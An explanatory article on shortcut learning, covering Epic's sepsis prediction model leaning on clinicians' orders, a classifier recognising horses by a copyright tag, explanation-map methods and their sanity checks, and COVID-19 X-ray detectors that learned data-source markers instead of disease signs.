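The 2021 study counted predictions made until a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Doctors often start treatment earlier, so some of those predictions came too late to give them new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, to see how well the model performed before doctors had recognised the illness. They dated recognition to the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

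For each hospitalisation, the researchers took the highest score the model gave before a cut-off time, and tried three different cut-off times. A score of 6 or more again counted as an alert.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

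Since 4.9% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, alerts issued at random would also have been correct about 5% of the time.

The 0.87 in the first row comes from an external test, since Epic had not used Michigan's data to develop the model. A hospital that tested the model on its own patients over their whole stay could have found the same figure and felt safe installing it. A shortcut like the metal token fails at a new hospital, but this one still works there because doctors everywhere order cultures and antibiotics for suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found it because they knew the order in which events enter a patient's record and cut the data accordingly.

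Part of the fall occurred because models have less data early in a stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of recognition, and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues trained a comparison model on vital signs, nurses' scores, demographic details and past visits, without any orders. When they moved the cut-off back to the first order, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. As a rough division, more than half of the fall for Epic's model came from having less data earlier in the stay, and the rest from reliance on doctors' decisions.

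The comparison model also shows that removing every order from the inputs would not have been enough. The model would no longer have copied the doctors, but its ranking of patients before the first order would still have been close to chance. Removing only antibiotics would probably have left other traces of the doctors' suspicion. When predictions were cut off at the first antibiotic or fluid order, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.55. With a cut-off at the first blood culture or lactate test, the AUROC was 0.49, although those tests tend to come earlier, which makes the task harder.

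In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the same model had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% figure matches a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that study prone to bias because Cull and colleagues identified sepsis patients through billing codes. If a new alert makes staff look harder for sepsis, they will record more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases will fall even if no patient does better.

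A randomised comparison at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, is stronger evidence. Emergency patients whose staff could see the warnings got antibiotics sooner, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, than those given usual care. This is compatible with a poor AUROC before the first order, because an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still lead staff to give antibiotics sooner. The alerts may not have this effect everywhere, though. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

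### The second version

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it the following year. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that didn't exist when Epic built the first one. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic had also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data. The new version also replaces logistic regression's list of weights with gradient-boosted trees, which are harder to read. Such a model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

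Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Staff saw alerts from version 2 while version 1 calculated its scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and version 2's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the other measures, they set the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases.

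| Wong and colleagues, version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Few of the alerts are correct because sepsis is rare. Of 10,000 encounters at Michigan, 410 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 246. Its specificity, the share of encounters without sepsis that it does not flag, is 0.83, so it also flags 17% of the other 9,590 encounters, or about 1,630. Therefore, 246 of roughly 1,876 alerts are correct, which is 13%.

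In the 2021 study, the first version had the same specificity at Michigan as the new one, and 12% of its alerts were correct. The new version catches 60% of sepsis cases, up from 33%, but sepsis was rarer in this study (4.1% of encounters, compared with 7% of hospitalisations in the 2021 study), which lowers the share of alerts that are correct. If the rate were still 7%, about 21% of the new version's alerts would be correct. The 4.1% also leaves out many early cases. The researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count result is not yet available. Counting those cases as missed would lower the share of cases flagged from 60% to about 42%.

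### What the improvement can be credited to

It is unclear whether Epic fixed the model by relying less on antibiotics, because the predictors, the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the local training all changed together, and no published comparison isolates the effect of any one of them. The comparison between versions also favored version 2, because the researchers scored both versions by the definition of sepsis on which Epic had trained version 2, and every site had tuned version 2, but not version 1, to its own patients.

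Two other studies give some idea of how much each change matters. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing the scores to staff. They evaluated the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis and obtained AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The choice of definition alone can therefore change the AUROC by 0.09, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of the four sites.

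Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, without first training it locally. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four sites where it had been tuned. Local training may therefore not be essential for an AUROC that high, but the comparison is between different hospitals, so it isn't conclusive.

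Tuttle and colleagues also question the usual practice of evaluating these models on each patient's highest score. For patients with sepsis, they took that score from the eight hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay did not count. The model also had little time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, whose median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for some hours. When the researchers simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one for the same patient.

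The tuned model did better on a similar measure at Mass General Brigham, where the AUROC for single predictions over eight hours was 0.84. Local training and the method of evaluation may each explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results, so a model could not raise its score just by predicting higher risk soon after admission, when sepsis usually appears.

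The evidence that version 2 no longer follows the doctors is encouraging but mixed. The drop at the four sites, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, was much smaller than version 1's drop at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues also found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they removed predictions made after an order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. However, they time Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, so they had few predictions to remove. Lactate tests do not affect that timing, and when they removed predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still far above chance. The model's inputs also still include the medicines that staff have given.

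The labels also still depend on doctors' decisions. As these studies apply Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics. At the four sites, where staff saw the alerts, a false alarm could have led a doctor to order both, and the patient might then have met the definition. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the number of sepsis cases did not rise after the new version went live. The Boston tests avoided it by hiding the scores. None of the studies avoids the opposite error, which occurs when a patient has sepsis and nobody recognises or treats it. That patient counts as not having sepsis, and an alert that could have saved them counts as a false alarm.

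## Horse photographs with a printed source tag: finding shortcuts with explanation maps

Hospital records have named features, and an auditor can count the words in a text, but in a photograph somebody has to notice a feature before anyone can measure it. An explanation map is a picture showing how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. It may help people notice a part of the photograph they would otherwise ignore.

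Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used such maps to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of program that summarises the small patterns in a picture as a long list of numbers and computes a weighted sum of them for each kind of object. Both were scored by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain the object above the rest. The network was much better at finding sheep (74.0% compared with 49.6%), but the two were almost level for horses (81.6% and 80.5%).

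The maps showed that the two classifiers had reached these scores differently. The network's output for "horse" came mostly from pixels on the animal, while the Fisher classifier's came mostly from the bottom left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small copyright tag giving the photograph's source. The held-out test pictures had the tags too, so relying on them raised the classifier's score. Researchers had worked with the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing.

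In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) checked the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher classifier called it a horse.

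The tag can't explain the whole score, because four out of five horse pictures had no tag. Many of those pictures came from riding competitions, and the classifier used the hurdles to identify them. It recognised boats by the water below them and labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

Lapuschkin and colleagues think pretraining protected the network. ImageNet has categories for zebras and sorrel horses, so the network already had suitable features when fine-tuning began. Their explanation agrees with the cat and dog experiment of Lim and colleagues, in which a pretrained network relied less on colour. But the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, because the network also received smaller pictures, in which a tag is harder to read, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 2012 edition of the photographs.

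### Passing a score back to the pixels

Both studies made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score among the pixels by working backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron holds some share of the score, called its relevance, and passes it on to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j,

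where R_j is the relevance of neuron j and z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to it, usually the output of i times the weight of the connection. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, its two inputs get 4 and 2. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it gets from each. Because every neuron passes on exactly what it holds, the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original output. A pixel with negative relevance counted against the answer.

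The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel out. If they are 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the same relevance of 6 turns into 180 and −174. One remedy adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator. With an ε of 1, the two inputs get about 16.4 and −15.8. These values are less extreme, but they add up to only about 0.5, so most of the relevance is lost. Another remedy divides twice the relevance among the positive contributions and minus one times the relevance among the negative ones. The inputs then get 12 and −6, which still add up to 6. The researchers used the first remedy for the Fisher classifier and the second for the network.

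Bach and colleagues also tested whether the Fisher classifier's maps reflected its behaviour. They replaced regions of a picture with random content, and the classifier's score fell faster when they started with the most relevant regions than when they chose regions in random order. The ε version did best in this test, even though it loses relevance during the calculation.

### Sorting the maps

A person still has to inspect the maps, and a large dataset yields thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person needs to inspect only a few groups. SpRAy first computes a map for every picture of one kind of object and shrinks each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. It then links every map to its nearest neighbours, the maps whose relevance lies in the most similar places.

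The researchers estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix, L = D − W. W has a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and D lists how many links each map has. If the maps fall into four groups with no links between the groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

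SpRAy sorted the Fisher classifier's explanation maps for horse pictures into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two contained the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy only sorts the maps, so a person has to decide that a rider is acceptable evidence of a horse and the tag is not. It also compares the maps by where the relevance lies, not by what is there, so a tag that appeared in a different place in each picture would probably be harder to find.

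SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the pretrained network. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty margins of each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this. When they filled the margins differently, the network's output for aeroplanes changed considerably.

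### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A map can look convincing and still reveal little about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of map by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. Gradient maps, which show how strongly the output would react to a small change in each pixel, changed. So did Grad-CAM, which applies a similar idea to the network's last convolutional layer and marks broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers were random.

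In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model.

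This criticism partly applies to relevance propagation. In ReLU networks without constant terms, the ε version gives the same result as multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Maps made this way still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized, although their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals, so anyone who judged such a map by its outline would be misled. The horse finding is better supported because the researchers changed the tag and saw the classifier's answer change, which is evidence whether or not the map was accurate.

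*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the task. If a picture contains a single object, almost any map will outline it, whether the weights are trained or random. The researchers built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the right object for the trained models and gave visibly different maps for a model with random weights, so it passed. They add that nobody knows what the correct map looks like, which makes any such test hard to interpret.

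### The right region for the wrong reason

Even an accurate explanation map shows only where the evidence is. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) studied this by training separate models on full medical images, on images with the medically relevant region removed, and on that region alone. They used a rectangular box in two of the five versions so that the models could not learn from the outline of the hidden organ.

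On 93,203 chest X-rays, models given images without the lungs had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for each of five conditions, with pneumonia the lowest. A model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUROC of 0.60 for pneumonia. A radiology resident found 2 of the 35 conditions in images without the lungs. Some conditions do leave signs outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart, but the gap between the models and the resident suggests that the models also used something with no medical meaning. For images without the lungs, the explanation maps highlighted the edges, and the researchers could see nothing there to explain the highlighting.

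For the eye photographs, the maps could not rule out that the model was detecting glaucoma by the size of the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The maps highlighted the disc, which doctors also use, and models had an AUROC of 0.78 when given only the disc and 0.58 when it was missing. But doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow inside it, and the size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma. When the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc for one diagnosis and not for the other, the AUROC of the disc-only model rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so the model was evidently sensitive to size. This doesn't prove that it diagnosed real patients by the size of their discs, because the researchers had changed the size of the cut-out rather than of the disc itself.

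### Statistical tests for a named attribute

A statistical comparison may still find a shortcut that people can't see in a map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that tests whether a model relies on a particular attribute, such as a patient's sex. It compares three models: the one being audited, a reference model trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is balanced, and a model trained to predict the attribute itself.

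OSCAR divides each explanation map into regions, ranks them by importance and takes the median rank of each region over the test set. It then measures how closely the audited model's ranking matches the attribute model's, controlling for the reference model's ranking. In one experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair, and all but 50 of the 10,000 training faces were blond women or non-blond men. The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50. It fell and eventually became negative as the researchers added more blond men and dark-haired women.

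To check that such a correlation is not due to chance, they shuffle the regions 10,000 times and count how often a correlation as large appears. Shuffling ignores the fact that neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, so the test probably overstates the significance. The correlation fell as the data became more balanced, which is better evidence.

They also used the results to repair the model by reducing the influence of the suspicious regions at test time. For the ResNet-50, accuracy in the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. With randomly rearranged weights, it stayed at about 21%. When the same repair was applied to chest X-rays, one network gained about four points and another lost about one, perhaps because the signs of a patient's sex are spread over the whole image.

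To use OSCAR, the auditor has to suspect an attribute, have labels for it and use aligned images. OSCAR also needs enough balanced data to train the reference model, and a designer with that data could consider using the reference model instead.

A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the pictures. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore make the same comparison for each picture and describe the results as mixtures of eight recurring patterns. They tried this on faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions. A person can look at the pictures most typical of each pattern. For one pattern in the face data, the model had misclassified nine of the ten most typical pictures, and nine of the ten showed men.

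The patterns also help people decide which pictures to check. The researchers measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test set and used those rates to rank the pictures in the other half. The top 20% of pictures contained well over 20% of the errors. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the model while strengthening the task regions gave uneven results. On chest X-rays, it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 36.9 to 24.1 points in a vision transformer, but by only 0.1 points in a ResNet-50. The method tests one known attribute at a time. The researchers also warn that a highlighted region may not be important to the model, because the score also counts regions that two models both rank unexpectedly low.

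### Turning explanations into words

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that looks for shortcuts without requiring the auditor to name one in advance. The method divides a sound clip into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes. It keeps the most important tenth of the clip, and six audio-language models describe the sounds in it. A language model then condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts for each class, keeping those supported by at least three of the six models.

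The researchers tested this on classifiers trained with deliberately biased data. In one dataset, every clip of applause also contained laughter. The classifier's average accuracy on applause and other clips was 94% when the applause came with laughter and 87% when it did not. With five of the six models, "laughter" was among the sounds reported as leading to the answer "applause". Four of the five biased classifiers had learned a shortcut. The method named three of these shortcuts but described the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, only as a "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned its planted shortcut, a clock in recordings of dogs, and no clock appeared in the list.

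Some of the concepts were wrong. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the method listed "explosion", apparently because the audio-language models mislabeled the clapping, and "beep", which was probably music that the method had cut short. A person has to listen to the clips to find such mistakes, and must also decide which of the correct concepts are shortcuts, because the list doesn't mark "laughter" as worse evidence than "applause".

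### Shortcuts in pretrained models

The audio classifiers used a pretrained encoder with unchanged weights, and Sourget and colleagues retrained only the last part of an ImageNet network. The blue strips behind the aeroplanes also turned up in a pretrained model. Such audits can therefore find shortcuts in pretrained models, but the planted shortcuts and the blue strips came from data or processing that researchers added for the task. An auditor looking for a shortcut from the pretraining data would have far more data to examine and might not have access to it.

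Pretraining data can also affect how strongly a model relies on shortcuts in the data it is later trained on. Sourget and colleagues cite an experiment by Juodelyte and others on chest X-rays and CT scans, in which networks pretrained on ImageNet performed about as well as those pretrained on radiology images but were more affected by shortcuts.

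## COVID-19 detectors trained on X-rays from different sources

A printed tag revealed the label in about a fifth of the horse photographs, but in many of the datasets that researchers assembled to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, almost every image contained such a clue. Early in 2020 there were few X-rays of the new disease, but hospitals had published large collections from earlier years, when nobody could have had it. Many teams took their positive examples from one source and their negative ones from another. A detector could then use any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images, to tell positive examples from negative ones.

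Some differences between the sources were much larger than lettering. Researchers who reviewed papers on COVID-19 imaging from January to early October 2020 found 62 that described their methods well enough to assess, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Sixteen of these papers used pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five as the comparison group, so a model could do well by telling adults from children. In 48 of the 62 papers, the developers tested their models only on held-out data, which had the same fault as the training data.

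### Two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia

The pneumonia detector that identified hospitals by a metal token had already shown this danger. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both hospitals together, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

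The model also did worse when tested on each of its own hospitals separately, with AUROCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined test was easier because it included comparisons between patients of different hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on that test. That figure is the average of Mount Sinai's share of the pneumonia cases (about 91%) and the NIH's share of the other X-rays (about 80%).

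To confirm that the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUROC, held-out test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
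| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana scores are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. Even so, the held-out score was significantly higher than the Indiana score in every group except the balanced one. A designer who chose among these five models by held-out score would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana.

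Covering the metal token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the X-rays could also identify the hospital. A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Sources can also differ within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers and different rates of pneumonia (41.1% and 32.8%). The researchers noticed how different the X-rays looked only when they inspected them by hand.

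### Near-perfect scores on held-out X-rays

The source of an X-ray almost determined its label in the COVID-19 data, an even stronger link than the one between hospital and label in the pneumonia data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind to see what models learned from it. Their Dataset I combined 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, 312 of them from patients with COVID-19, with 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. A program that could only tell the two collections apart would have an AUROC above 0.999 on this data.

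The 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays in Dataset II all came from the Valencia region of Spain, which was supposed to make it a better dataset. However, the negative X-rays came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on each dataset separately and tested each trained network on both. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a dissertation that includes the study, reports the scores. The network trained on Dataset I had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on Dataset II. The network trained on Dataset II had an AUROC of 0.995 on held-out images from its own dataset and 0.70 on Dataset I. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and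 the second lost about 60%.

The choice of network made little difference. Three designs that other teams had developed or adapted for COVID-19 showed the same kind of drop, as did several general-purpose ones.

### Tests for the cause

Performance can drop on external data for reasons other than a shortcut. Very large networks may be more prone to learning accidental patterns, so DeGrave and colleagues tried two simpler models, an older image network and a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. Both still performed worse on external data than on internal test data.

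The meaning of the label might also have changed. An X-ray in a scientific paper probably shows visible signs of COVID-19. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient with clear lungs can test positive. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia X-rays, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of the disease. The network trained on the new labels had an AUROC of 0.74 on Dataset I, compared with 0.70 with the original labels, but this difference was well within the variation between training runs.

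Explanation maps gave more direct evidence. The researchers made them with a gradient method that compares each X-ray with many others. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and arrows that authors had drawn on published figures. They often highlighted the letters or tokens that technicians place on an X-ray to show left or right, and the style of these markers differed between the collections.

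To see what would have to change for a negative X-ray to look positive, the researchers also trained two networks to alter X-rays. G changes negative X-rays until another network can't distinguish them from real positive ones, and F does the reverse. Training also penalises any difference between an original X-ray x and F(G(x)), which discourages unnecessary changes. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

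These changes show how the two collections differ, but not necessarily what the COVID-19 detectors used, so the researchers tested the detectors on the altered images. DeGrave reports that, measured against the original labels, the AUROC fell from 0.99 or more to 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the detectors usually gave higher COVID-19 scores to originally negative images than to originally positive ones. The altered features must have included most of what the detectors relied on, but the networks had changed the lungs and the markers together, so this test could not show how much the detectors relied on each.

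Researchers swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, and the detector's predictions changed. For the negative X-ray, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive one, the odds fell by a factor of about 280, but the predicted probability was still 98.7%, so the marker was not the only evidence. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score as much. In a repeat of the experiment on 20 randomly chosen X-rays with markers, the markers again had a significantly larger effect than random patches. Copying a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collections, also raised the predicted odds.

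The teams that developed the original detectors also used explanation maps, but several published maps of only one to three X-rays and noticed no shortcut. DeGrave recommends examining a sample large enough to represent the whole dataset, and admits that this takes a lot of work.

### Shortcuts that an external test shares

The drop from 0.992 to 0.76 reflects only the shortcuts that stopped working in Valencia. A shortcut that works in both datasets also raises the external score, as doctors' orders did for Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to move. A pneumonia model that recognised portable scans might score well at many hospitals and still be of little use to a doctor.

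DeGrave and colleagues tested whether their networks could detect two such features, the patient's sex and the projection (whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front). After retraining, the networks identified both features with an AUROC of about 0.95 or more on held-out and external X-rays. In both datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive collection than of the negative one. Half of the networks' original performance had disappeared on external data, and shared shortcuts might explain part of the rest, so the researchers concluded that only a minority of that performance came from signs of the disease.

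This conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much each shared feature contributed. Sex by itself cannot have contributed much, because in Dataset II about 57% of the positive X-rays and 49% of the negative ones were of men. A rule that used only sex would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.54.

Projection is a much stronger clue, but it does not work the same way in both datasets. In Dataset II, 58.1% of the positive X-rays and 4.7% of the negative ones were front to back, so projection alone gives an AUROC of about 0.77. In Dataset I, front-to-back X-rays were more common in the NIH collection (40%) than in the collection from publications (26%), so the same rule would score about 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Projection therefore probably contributed to the drop. The position of the patient's body in the picture is a better candidate for a shared shortcut, because it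 differed between positive and negative X-rays in the same way in both datasets.

### Positives and negatives from the same hospitals

DeGrave describes an experiment in which the researchers removed the markers by cropping every X-ray to its centre, then retrained the networks. The scores on external data did not improve. The swaps had shown that the markers mattered, so the retrained networks probably relied on other traces of the source instead, such as the size of the heart's outline or the overall brightness.

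Changing the data worked better. The Valencia project had also published X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and period as its positive ones. The researchers combined the two collections as Dataset III, which was about a twentieth the size of Dataset II. A network trained on it had an AUROC of 0.79 on held-out X-rays and 0.80 on Dataset I. Compared with the network trained on Dataset II, its held-out score was about 0.2 lower and its score on Dataset I was 0.1 higher, so a team that looked only at held-out scores would have rejected the better dataset.

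The researchers also judged that the explanation maps showed less reliance on shortcuts for 19 of 21 randomly chosen X-rays, though some attention to irrelevant regions remained. The 0.80 may be somewhat inflated, because the external test used Dataset I, whose positive and negative X-rays came from different sources.

Janizek says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that better data had a very sizable effect, while new network designs had a limited one. Janizek and DeGrave advise that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, and that doctors help identify likely confounders before anyone trains a model.

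### Detectors for contrast and sharpness

Even X-rays from the same hospitals can differ in contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Cropping the borders doesn't remove these differences, because they affect the lungs just as much. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to look for such differences in a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it.

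They took 46,894 X-rays without abnormal findings from a hospital in Boston and divided them randomly into two halves. They changed the contrast in one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Disease could not distinguish the halves, so the network had to learn the difference in contrast. They trained another network the same way, changing sharpness instead of contrast.

Each detector then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 data from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. The positive and negative X-rays there came from the same hospitals and the same months, so a detector should not be able to separate them. The AUROCs were near chance, between 0.47 and 0.56, which also makes it unlikely that the detectors were responding to COVID-19 itself, since the disease can change the appearance of the lungs. In the second test, the researchers added an artificial difference in contrast or sharpness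 between the two classes, and the matching detector separated them perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues applied the detectors to four other COVID-19 datasets. One was COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled from several sources. The others came from the University of Wisconsin, from Valencia, and from MIDRC, a large collection with X-rays from many institutions. On COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative X-rays with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with an AUROC of 0.81, although neither had been trained to detect COVID-19. On the other three datasets, both detectors had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

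The researchers then trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, and tested both elsewhere.

| Training data | AUROC, held-out test | Wisconsin | Valencia | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

These results agree with those for Dataset III. When positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals, scores were between 0.75 and 0.80 on both held-out data and other data. A score of 0.99 or 1.00 should therefore have made designers suspicious.

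The comparison does not show that contrast and sharpness caused the COVIDx model's failure, because its data sources probably differed in many other ways. Passing shows only that a dataset is clean with respect to these two features, and any other feature would need its own detector.

The detectors also separated real X-rays from X-rays made by an image generator. The generated images looked convincing, but the contrast detector had an AUROC of 0.05, equivalent to 0.95 with the labels reversed. A team that used generated X-rays to make up for a shortage in one class could therefore introduce a new source difference between the classes.

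### What changed, and what did not

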